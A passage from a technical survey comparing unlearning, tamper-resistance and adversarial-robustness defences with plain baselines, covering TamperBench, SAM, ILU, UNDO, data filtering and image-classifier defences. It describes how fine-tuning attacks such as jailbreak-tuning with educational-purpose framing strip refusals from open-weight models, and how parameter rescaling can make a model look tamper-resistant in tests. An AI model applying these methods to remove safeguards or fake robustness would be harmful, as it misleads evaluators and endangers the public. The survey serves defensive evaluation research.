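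Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the retain set, which contained none of the deleted pictures. Accuracy on the deleted pictures barely changed for the retrained reference but rose to nearly 100% for the models unlearned with SCRUB and random relabelling. All the models had the same extra training, so the retained pictures alone can't have caused the rise, and the unlearned models must have kept some influence from the deleted ones. The result was similar when the deleted pictures came from all ten classes, and it held for a larger network and on CIFAR-100.

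The result depended on which pictures were deleted. With typical or randomly chosen airplanes, the retrained reference was already almost perfect on them before the extra training, so a relearning test could not reveal anything. A researcher who deleted random pictures would have found no difference between the unlearned models and the reference, and might have concluded that unlearning had worked.

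Siddiqui and colleagues also found that methods that left the weights close to the original model's, such as SCRUB and random relabelling, were the most vulnerable. Continued training with a penalty on large weights moved the weights further and resisted better. A developer can measure this distance using only the original and unlearned weights, without a retrained reference. However, a small distance is only a warning sign, and measuring it does not test what the model knows.

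It is uncertain how far these findings apply to language models. Removing the influence of particular pictures is a better-defined task than removing a subject such as virology, which a model can partly infer from its remaining knowledge. Quantization can bring back removed knowledge in language models, but in these image classifiers it had little effect until the precision was so low that they stopped working.

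## Comparing tamper-resistance methods with cheaper ones

A little fine-tuning brings back much of the knowledge removed from a model, so researchers have proposed dozens of methods to make safeguards survive it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2025) reviews this work and observes that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When outside researchers run the attacks, even the best defences last only several hundred steps.

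One reason for the gap is that each paper uses its own test. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares the evaluations of four defences, including TAR. Of the six measures of safety or usefulness it lists, only MMLU appears in more than one of the four papers, and no two papers share a measure of safety. In response, *TAMPERBENCH*, which Casper co-wrote, provides a shared set of attacks and scores with open code.

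### Twenty-one models under the same attacks

In TamperBench's main experiments, an attacker who has a model's weights tries to make it comply with harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The experiments cover 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence already applied, each released by the developers of its defence.

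The comparison covers nine kinds of tampering. Two train the model on harmful answers, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, and a third uses harmful answers in French. Three more, known as jailbreak-tuning, add a fixed pattern to the harmful training examples. In the "competing objectives" version, each request asks for uncensored output for an educational purpose, and each answer opens with a warning before complying. The embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged and searches for artificial input vectors that make the model answer harmful requests. The last two train the model on harmless book text, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguard by accident.

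For every kind except the embedding attack, an automated search tried 40 settings on each model. It varied the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, the learning-rate schedule and the prompt template. Let $H(h)$ be the harmfulness of the model after an attack with settings $h$, $U(h)$ its usefulness afterwards and $U_0$ its usefulness before. The reported result is

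$$\max_h\;H(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(h)\ge 0.9\,U_0$$

Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Usefulness is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

The cap on lost usefulness excludes attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests but leave it much less capable. Without the cap, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful after full fine-tuning had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. It would comply with a request for help with a weapon, but its help would probably be worthless.

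Even with the cap, the worst attack on each of the 21 models gave a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Competing objectives was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21, with a mean score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored almost as high, at 0.82, or 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker gains little from using the more sophisticated method.

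Some of the lower scores reflect worse answers rather than greater safety. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, yet the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. Researchers who test a defence on a small model could mistake poor answers for resistance.

### What the released TAR checkpoint gained and lost

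Most of the five defended models were as easy to tamper with as the original. TAR was the main exception. It lowered worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76, and after malicious attacks the model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also scored the replies with a second evaluator, a small model trained for the purpose. Its average score over the malicious attacks was 0.41 with TAR and 0.76 without a defence.

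Even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and roughly 10% expected from random guessing. Part of the loss comes from the answer format, because in 22% of its replies TAR wrote out an option without giving the letter that the scoring program needs. When a language model graded the replies instead, TAR's score rose to 24%. Format therefore accounts for about six points of the 27-point gap (the paper's main text says eight), and wrong answers account for the rest. Qi and colleagues had found similar damage with other tests.

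The damage also makes TAR's harmfulness score harder to interpret. The cap is relative to each model's own starting point, so an attack on TAR was allowed to lower accuracy by no more than 1.8 points. With 560 questions, the standard error of a score of 18% is 1.6 points, so chance may have excluded some effective attacks and let in others. TAR also starts with so little ability that its scores may overstate how useful its attacked versions would be to a criminal. That is a kind of protection, but a developer could also get it by releasing a worse model.

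### Tuning the defences too

Testing released checkpoints does not show whether a defence would do better on another model. Hossain and colleagues therefore rebuilt seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the settings from the original papers. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune or SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models trained to follow instructions. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

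CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, but average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. CTRL rewrites its training data to make the text more predictable. A simple baseline, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without the rewriting, lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy just as much, so CTRL's drop in accuracy came from the data or the training settings rather than the rewriting.

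A reimplemented defence can fail because of mistakes in the new code, so checks on that code matter. Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.18 to 0.03 in a test on Llama-2-7B, and the reimplemented T-Vaccine did slightly better than its original paper reported. RSN-Tune showed no benefit, but neither did its developers' own code. SDD had little effect at its published learning rate, so Hossain and colleagues used one 40 times higher. They then reproduced its main pattern, though not its exact numbers.

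Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, such as customers who fine-tune a model on a company's servers with a few harmful examples hidden among ordinary ones. To test the defences against this kind of attacker, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. They found the strongest attack within these limits on each undefended model, tuned Booster and a variant of TAR against it for 30 trials each, and then searched again for the strongest attacks on the tuned defences.

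Tuning helped. Booster trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning achieves as little as possible. Harmfulness under the weak attack was 0.56 for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, and the tuned Booster cut it to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also lessened the damage to general ability in five of six cases. But under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

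Booster's claim thus holds on some models in a narrower setting. The result is weaker evidence about TAR, because the variant simulates one attack step instead of the original's 64. The defences also received fewer trials than the attacks, and a defence tuned against full-strength attacks might resist them better.

Other limits apply to the whole study. Hossain and colleagues didn't tune the embedding attack, which takes seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so its milder results may understate the danger. Their tests of larger models were preliminary, though Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93 after harmful LoRA training. A model that refuses to discuss a virus differs from one that never learned about it, so these results don't settle whether unlearning or data filtering can resist tampering.

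### Sharpness-aware and invariance training

TAR is expensive because it rehearses whole attacks. Two cheaper methods try to get the same protection from a small addition to ordinary unlearning.

Chongyu Fan and colleagues proposed one of them in 2025, in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. They combined NPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older technique for training models that tolerate small changes to their weights. With $\ell_f$ for the forget loss, $\ell_r$ for the retain loss and $\gamma$ for the balance between them, the objective is

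$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Ordinary unlearning makes $\ell_f$ low at one set of weights. If the loss rises steeply nearby, a few steps of fine-tuning can undo the unlearning. SAM targets the worst change $\delta$ within a small distance $\rho$ and lowers the loss there. In practice it approximates that change with one step, $\delta=\rho\,\nabla\ell_f/\|\nabla\ell_f\|$, which amounts to simulating a single, very short attack and adds only one gradient calculation per update.

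The other method is invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. It adds a penalty calculated on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that is unrelated to the forget set, by default the GSM8K mathematics problems:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w\cdot f_\theta;\mathcal{D})\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

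Here $\ell_u$ is the whole unlearning loss, $f_\theta$ is the model's output and $w$ is a dummy number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not improve performance on $\mathcal{D}$. This is meant to make later training on such a task change the model less, so that it is less likely to disturb the unlearning. One number is a weak check on billions of weights, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Using three datasets for the penalty instead of one brought no further benefit.

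Wang and colleagues compared ILU with TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on six ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and judging the sentiment of film reviews, and measured WMDP accuracy a quarter of the way through, halfway and at the end. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, and LAT stands for latent adversarial training. The original model scored 72%.

| Method | WMDP accuracy after unlearning | Average during later fine-tuning | Training time, minutes |
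|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 27 | 39 | 15 |
| NPO with LAT | 28 | 36 | 21 |
| NPO with ILU | 27 | 30 | 118 |
| TAR | 28 | 30 | 7,442 |

ILU matched TAR at resisting fine-tuning for unrelated purposes, with two hours of training instead of five days. The comparison did not include attackers who train the model on hazardous text, which is the threat TAR was designed to withstand.

Even against harmless fine-tuning, the advantage may be smaller on other checkpoints. In the replication in the previous section, training on school mathematics restored most of the accuracy that RMU with ILU had removed, even though ILU normally uses mathematics data to prepare the model for later fine-tuning.

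Wang and colleagues did test ILU and SAM against a relearning attack on another model, Zephyr-7B, training it once on 60 samples from the forget set. The recovered shares below are based on the original model's WMDP accuracy of 64%.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48 | 63 | 94% |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 50 | 30% |
| NPO with SAM | 44 | 46 | 10% |
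| RMU | 32 | 64 | 100% |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 46 | 44% |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 40 | 20% |

SAM did better than ILU with both unlearning methods. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that SAM is designed to withstand this kind of attack, while ILU is designed only for unrelated tasks. That explanation is reasonable, but a real attacker would use hazardous text. Each of the six models also faced only one short attack, so the table can't show how long the protection lasts.

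A third proposal, random noise augmentation, is sometimes grouped with these methods but addresses a different problem. Dang Huu-Tien and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for models that fail when a harmless question contains a word from the forget set, the fault that Thaker and colleagues found in RMU. It adds a little random noise to the activations that the model should keep on retain-set text. This takes almost no extra computation, but answering such questions correctly would not show that a model resists fine-tuning.

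### How SAM does under a longer attack

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) gives SAM a much harder test. Following Deeb and Roger's design, it trains Llama-3.1-8B on four fifths of the forgotten facts and tests the model on the rest. For the two WMDP subjects, the attack makes 100 passes over the training facts.

The paper also proposes minor component unlearning (MCU), and combines SAM and MCU with an existing technique called collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR). CIR removes from each unlearning update the directions that many texts have in common. MLP Breaking, one of the underlying methods, pushes the outputs of some model layers to be at right angles to their original values. The table shows percentage accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack, where lower is better.

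| Method | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| NPO with SAM | 57.7 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU with SAM | 53.5 | 49.0 | 65.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| RMU with CIR and SAM | 49.2 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 43.3 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
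| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

The paper describes SAM's gains as inconsistent. SAM made almost no difference when added to NPO or RMU alone. When added to CIR, it sometimes helped a lot, as in the 8.7-point improvement for MLP Breaking on the cybersecurity questions, and sometimes did not help. It improved RMU with CIR by 14.6 points on biology, but MMLU accuracy fell from 63.7% to 57.2%.

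The two studies' results are compatible. SAM trains a model to withstand small changes to its weights. One pass over 60 samples causes small changes, while 100 passes over most of the forgotten facts probably cause large ones. The studies also used different models. The claim that SAM makes unlearning robust holds best for short attacks, and a fair statement of it would give the number of steps.

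The paper's own method is not clearly better either. CIR with SAM beats CIR with MCU on cybersecurity when added to MLP Breaking. The held-out sets are also small, with about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so one question changes the score by roughly 2.5 to 3.5 points. Differences of three points in either direction could easily be noise.

The paper's explanation for why knowledge returns is more useful than its ranking. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation tend to hold patterns that many texts share. Most unlearning methods mainly change these dominant directions. Under a simplified model of training, the share of the change that an attack reverses after $T$ steps in a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is

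$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If an attack has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only 2.3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss, so that more of the change happens where it is slow to reverse.

A control experiment supports this. With MLP Breaking and CIR, excluding the 32 most dominant directions left accuracy on the cybersecurity questions at 31.6% after the attack, while excluding 32 random directions left it at 37.6%. The paper also tests an attack in which someone with the original model trains the unlearned one to copy its activations. The paper calls this attack a stronger threat, but accuracy with MCU reached only 28.7%, less than after ordinary retraining, so the test adds little evidence of resistance on the cybersecurity questions.

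### Distilling the unlearned model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Bruce Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers discard many of a model's existing weights instead of making them hard to change back.

In an idealised experiment, a model with some unwanted knowledge was trained to copy the outputs of a model that had never had it. The copy behaved correctly, but a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. When a model with random weights was trained on the same outputs, the knowledge was much harder to restore. This is good evidence that matching a clean model's outputs is not enough to remove knowledge, because the old weights can keep an ability that the outputs no longer show.

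Their method is called UNDO, short for "unlearn, noise, distil on outputs". The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then mixes random weights into a copy of the unlearned model. The damaged copy is then trained to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, which is called distillation. Adding more noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but repairing the model then takes more training.

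In small experiments on language and arithmetic, Lee and colleagues reported that UNDO's strongest setting was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining would need, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO still needs far more computation than SAM or ILU, which only adjust a finished model.

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the relearning test used above, objected that a developer with a small labelled sample might do as well by training a classifier on it, using the classifier to filter the rest of the data, and retraining. If the classifier is accurate enough, UNDO no longer has the advantage of needing fewer labels, only that of using 20–40% less computation. UNDO should then be compared with retraining on data filtered by an imperfect classifier. Perfect filtering is a good upper limit for robustness,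 but it overstates how much labelling the alternative would require.

### Filtering the data before training

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including Casper, tested filtering at a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents about biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They reported that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times as much as existing post-training methods withstood. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering does not protect against someone who already has the relevant documents.

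This makes filtering the baseline that tamper-resistance methods have to beat, at least for hazardous knowledge. Filtering adds little to the cost of a model that a developer already plans to train. Applying it to an existing model means retraining from scratch, so a cheaper method would be most useful there, even if it offered less protection.

### Fast recovery without the information

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that the absence of information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. Domenic Rosati is also the lead author of RepNoise.

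Their argument starts from the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same model. In a language model's attention layers, the model multiplies vectors called queries by vectors called keys. Multiplying all the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing all the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves every product unchanged, so the rescaled model gives the same outputs and contains the same information.

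Dividing a model's attention key weights by $\alpha$ and multiplying its query weights by $\alpha$ leaves its outputs unchanged but changes how it learns. Suppose gradient descent with step size $\eta$ would change a key weight $k$ by $-\eta g$. The rescaled model stores $k'=k/\alpha$, whose gradient is $\alpha g$. The step changes $k'$ by $-\eta\alpha g$, which is the same as changing the original $k$ by $-\eta\alpha^2 g$. Similarly, the change to a query weight is divided by $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=8$, the keys effectively learn 64 times as fast and the queries 1/64 as fast. The rescaled versions all contain the same information, so any guarantee based only on that information has to hold for the version that relearns fastest.

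Rosati and colleagues tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* checkpoints, training them for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions with three seeds. The first accuracy column is for the questions used in the attack and the second for held-out questions.

| Model | Accuracy on attack questions | Held-out accuracy | Median steps to 60% on attack questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 | 125 |
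| Filtered | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered, $\alpha=8$ | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, $\alpha=1/24$ | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 | 225 |

Rescaling takes one pass over the query and key weights and needs no data, yet it removed the filtered model's apparent advantage on the attack questions. It also made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one. A developer could use rescaling to make a model look tamper-resistant in a standard test, even though an attacker could undo it just as easily.

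The paper's introduction goes further, calling the original tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization". The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. A later passage limits it to these runs and this number of steps, while the original claim extended to 10,000 steps. Accuracy on the attack questions can also reflect memorised answers as well as recovered knowledge. On held-out questions, which are better evidence of knowledge, the sped-up filtered model still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one, though with three seeds that gap is uncertain. An attacker would choose the best scale for either model, so the fastest versions of each should be compared. Slowing down only the unfiltered model shows that the ranking is fragile, but it doesn't show that filtering gives no protection.

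The theoretical part of the argument is harder to dispute. Suppose a model's last layer computes $W\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ are the features earlier layers extract from the question. If the developer sets $W$ to zero, the output is the same for every question, so it reveals nothing about the answers. But the gradient for $W$ still contains the features $\phi(x)$, so the model can learn as easily as before. Rosati and colleagues construct a case like this in which one step of training restores the behaviour.

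They also show that the order of training can matter when no information has been removed. In their simplest example, the model is a single number that starts at zero. It trains once on a harmful example with the value $+1$ or $-1$, and on harmless examples that pull it back towards zero. The harmful example's value can always be read from the sign of the final number, but the earlier that example comes, the less it affects the model's behaviour. The effect on relearning can be small, though. With 100 examples and a step size of 0.1 throughout, bringing the loss on the harmful example down to 0.01 takes 18 steps if that example came last and 19 if it came first. In experiments with Pythia-160M, a small language model, relearning also tended to be faster when the target data came later.

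All of these results concern speed, and they assume an attacker who already has training data with the right answers. If a filtered model never learned a fact and cannot infer it from others, an attacker without that data cannot recover it by rescaling the model or training it on other facts. Filtering can therefore keep dangerous knowledge from people who could not have supplied it themselves, even if it does little to slow down those who can. A claim that a model withstands a given number of fine-tuning steps needs separate tests against attacks that include preparation that takes little compute, such as rescaling.

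## Comparing adversarial and data-shift robustness with plain training

The usual tamper tests missed rescaling because their designers had not thought of it. Researchers defending image classifiers had a similar problem for years. They would report that a defence held against the attacks they knew, and someone else would soon break it with another. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that few defences had succeeded and that most papers proposing them were quickly shown to be wrong. The image work described here is older, mostly from 2018 to 2022, but one simple method held up and became the baseline for later defences.

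### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Let $\delta$ be the change to an image and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed. On CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255, so each colour value of each pixel can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training, in the version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues made standard, minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

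$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the change to the image that raises the loss most. An exact search would take far too long, so training approximates it with a few small gradient steps that stay within the limit. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. SAM and TAR, from the previous section, have the same two-level structure, but their simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the image.

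Adversarial training depends on its inner search for damaging changes. If the search misses them, the model trains on harmless changes, and anyone who later runs a better search will find the damaging ones.

### Two rounds of broken defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference. All nine papers argued that their methods were robust even when the attacker had the model's weights. Such an attacker normally follows the gradient towards a wrong answer. In seven of the nine, the design made the gradient useless to the attacker but left the classifier's mistakes in place. Some of these seven contained operations with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

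Athalye and colleagues built attacks that got around these obstacles. The attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly, under the conditions each paper had set. The table shows some of the results as percent accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Images | Originally reported | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
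| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33 | 0 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues tested a model that combined this encoding with adversarial training. They reproduced its published 80% accuracy under the original attack, but their own attack lowered it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding lowered robustness by about 17 points. The combined model had been trained on adversarial examples found by a weak search, and it was not robust to a stronger one.

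In the original paper's results, images designed to fool a different model lowered the encoded model's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the encoded model lowered it only to 80%. More access should make an attack stronger, so the attack with full access was probably not working properly.

The robustness claim for plain adversarial training held up because its gradients remain useful to an attacker. Attacks on it succeed on many images, but Mądry and colleagues had already included those successes in their reported accuracy of about 46%. They had also run the checks that would have exposed obfuscated gradients. The claim for the ninth defence, a related method called cascade adversarial training, held up too, but it was only 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation limit, where plain adversarial training keeps over 70%.

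Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of obfuscated gradients, such as an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still get its score from obfuscated gradients.

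By 2020 nearly every defence paper included an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and bypassed all of them. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. A common mistake had been to reuse an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

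Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the field. But they reported every defence they had chosen, and in all but one case the defence's own developers agreed that the attack worked. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding. They concluded that nobody had yet tested the underlying ideas hard enough to show a benefit, not that the ideas were worthless.

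### When to stop training

Papers that improved on adversarial training were more careful, and their gains looked smaller but more reliable. The best known method, TRADES, balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. Its reported error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, clearly lower than that of plain adversarial training.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, traced the difference to when training stopped. Ordinary classifiers usually keep improving on new images the longer they train, but adversarially trained ones do not. On CIFAR-10, the error rate of plain adversarial training under attack rose from 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate to 51.4% at the end. In a rerun of the public TRADES code, the error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end, so the published TRADES result also depended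 on stopping early.

Rice and colleagues then tested plain adversarial training on the same network and test as TRADES, keeping its best checkpoint. Its error was 42.3%, against the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Under their own, slightly stronger attack, the figures were 43.2% and 45.0%. Plain adversarial training therefore matches TRADES, but a lead of one or two points from single models is too small to show that it is better. If TRADES at its best checkpoint had been compared with plain adversarial training at the end of training, TRADES would have appeared about six points better because of the stopping rule alone. Unequal tuning of this kind also produces false winners among unlearning methods.

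Both results in this comparison come from checkpoints chosen using the test images, which a fair evaluation should avoid. Rice and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on a smaller network, using 1,000 held-out training images to choose the checkpoint. The error was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% from choosing on the test set.

They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, but only one clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, lowered the error to 40.2%. Even that method needed early stopping, because its error varied so much from one pass to the next that it averaged 47.1% at the end of training.

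### One step instead of many

Adversarial training is slow because it repeats the inner search for every batch of images. With seven search steps, each weight update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one. Researchers had tried a single step years earlier and dismissed it because the resulting models failed against stronger attacks.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that earlier single-step versions had failed because they began the search at the unaltered image. When the search began at a random point within the allowed range, one step was enough to give a robust model. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. "Speed-ups" are general techniques for fast training, such as lower numerical precision and a different learning-rate schedule.

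| Training method | Clean images | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image, with speed-ups | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| One step from a random point, with speed-ups | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| Seven steps, as first published | 87.3 | 45.8 | 4,966 |
| Seven steps, with speed-ups | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

Wong and colleagues describe the one-step method as just as effective as the slower seven-step method. It matches the seven-step method's published result in 12 minutes instead of more than three days, even though the published test used a weaker attack and a different network. The last row is a fairer comparison because it gives the seven-step method the same speed-ups. That version took just over an hour and was 4.6 points more robust than the one-step method. The one-step method comes close in under a fifth of the time, but most of its time saving over the original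 came from speed-ups that help both methods.

The one-step method is also sensitive to step size. With a step of 16/255 instead of 10/255, accuracy under attack fell to zero while accuracy on clean images rose to 86%. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, and it may explain why earlier researchers gave up on the method. One bad setting can make a simple baseline score very poorly, so a paper that reports such a score should show results for several settings.

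### RobustBench and the cost of robustness

Broken defences and mismatched tests made published scores hard to compare. To address this, *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that fixes the images, the size of the allowed change and the attack. It uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning.

Running the same attack on every model makes scores comparable, but that attack can't be tailored to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. A RobustBench score is therefore good evidence of robustness for ordinary adversarially trained networks, whose gradients work normally. A defence with an unusual design would still need testing with an attack designed for it.

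*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models across the leaderboard's four tracks in July 2026, the most recent from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the main track classified 75.3% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% of clean images. In 2018, plain adversarial training had achieved 47% under attack. The two tests used different attacks, but that alone can't explain a 28-point difference. Later researchers did improve on the baseline, partly by using much larger networks.

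Robustness papers rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up published accuracies for ordinarily trained networks and calculated the difference. The last column of the table covers the 90 models whose architecture exactly matches that of an ordinarily trained network. In the second track, the limit applies to the total change to the image, not to each pixel.

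| Track | Models | Mean accuracy, clean | Mean accuracy, under attack | Gap to ordinary training, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 |

The reference accuracies came from other people's training runs, so the ordinary and adversarially trained networks were not tuned equally. For ImageNet, Bunzel used accuracies from an older training recipe, though a better one exists. Against that reference, one adversarially trained network scores 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. Well-tuned ordinary networks would probably widen the gaps. *VanillaBench* also reports gaps of up to 29 points to the best ordinary classifier on each dataset, but those partly reflect the choice of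 network, so they are weaker evidence of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy.

### When the data change without an attacker

A classifier can also fail on new data that nobody has tampered with, such as scans from another hospital. Researchers who study domain generalisation train a model on several sources of data (domains) and test it on one left out of training. Their methods typically try to make the model rely on features that all the training domains share. The baseline, empirical risk minimisation, pools the training domains and minimises the average loss.

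Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) suspected that inconsistent experiments explained much of the reported progress. Papers differed in their datasets, their networks and how they chose the final model. Choosing the model is difficult because a developer has no data from the new domain to tune on. Holding back images from the training domains favors models that do well on familiar data, while holding back a whole training domain is closer to the real task. Tuning on the test domain gives an advantage that no real developer would have.

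"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three such rules. Carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best methods across all the datasets. The more complicated methods gave no consistent advantage when tested under the same conditions, though a particular method may still help with a particular kind of change in the data. The result does not mean that ordinary training copes well with new data.

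Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) offered a possible explanation in *Finding lost DG*. They derived a limit on the error in an unseen domain that depends on the model's complexity, and conjectured that existing methods help or fail according to how they trade complexity against fit to the training data. If so, a developer can make the same trade more directly by adding an ordinary complexity penalty and setting its strength with a held-out domain. Their results on DomainBed supported this.

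### Circuit breakers and a simple probe

Language models brought a new round of defences. One of the most prominent is circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed partly from RMU. The aim is to stop a model from completing a harmful answer whatever prompt led to it. With $\phi_0$ for the original model's activations and $\phi_\theta$ for the new model's, the loss is

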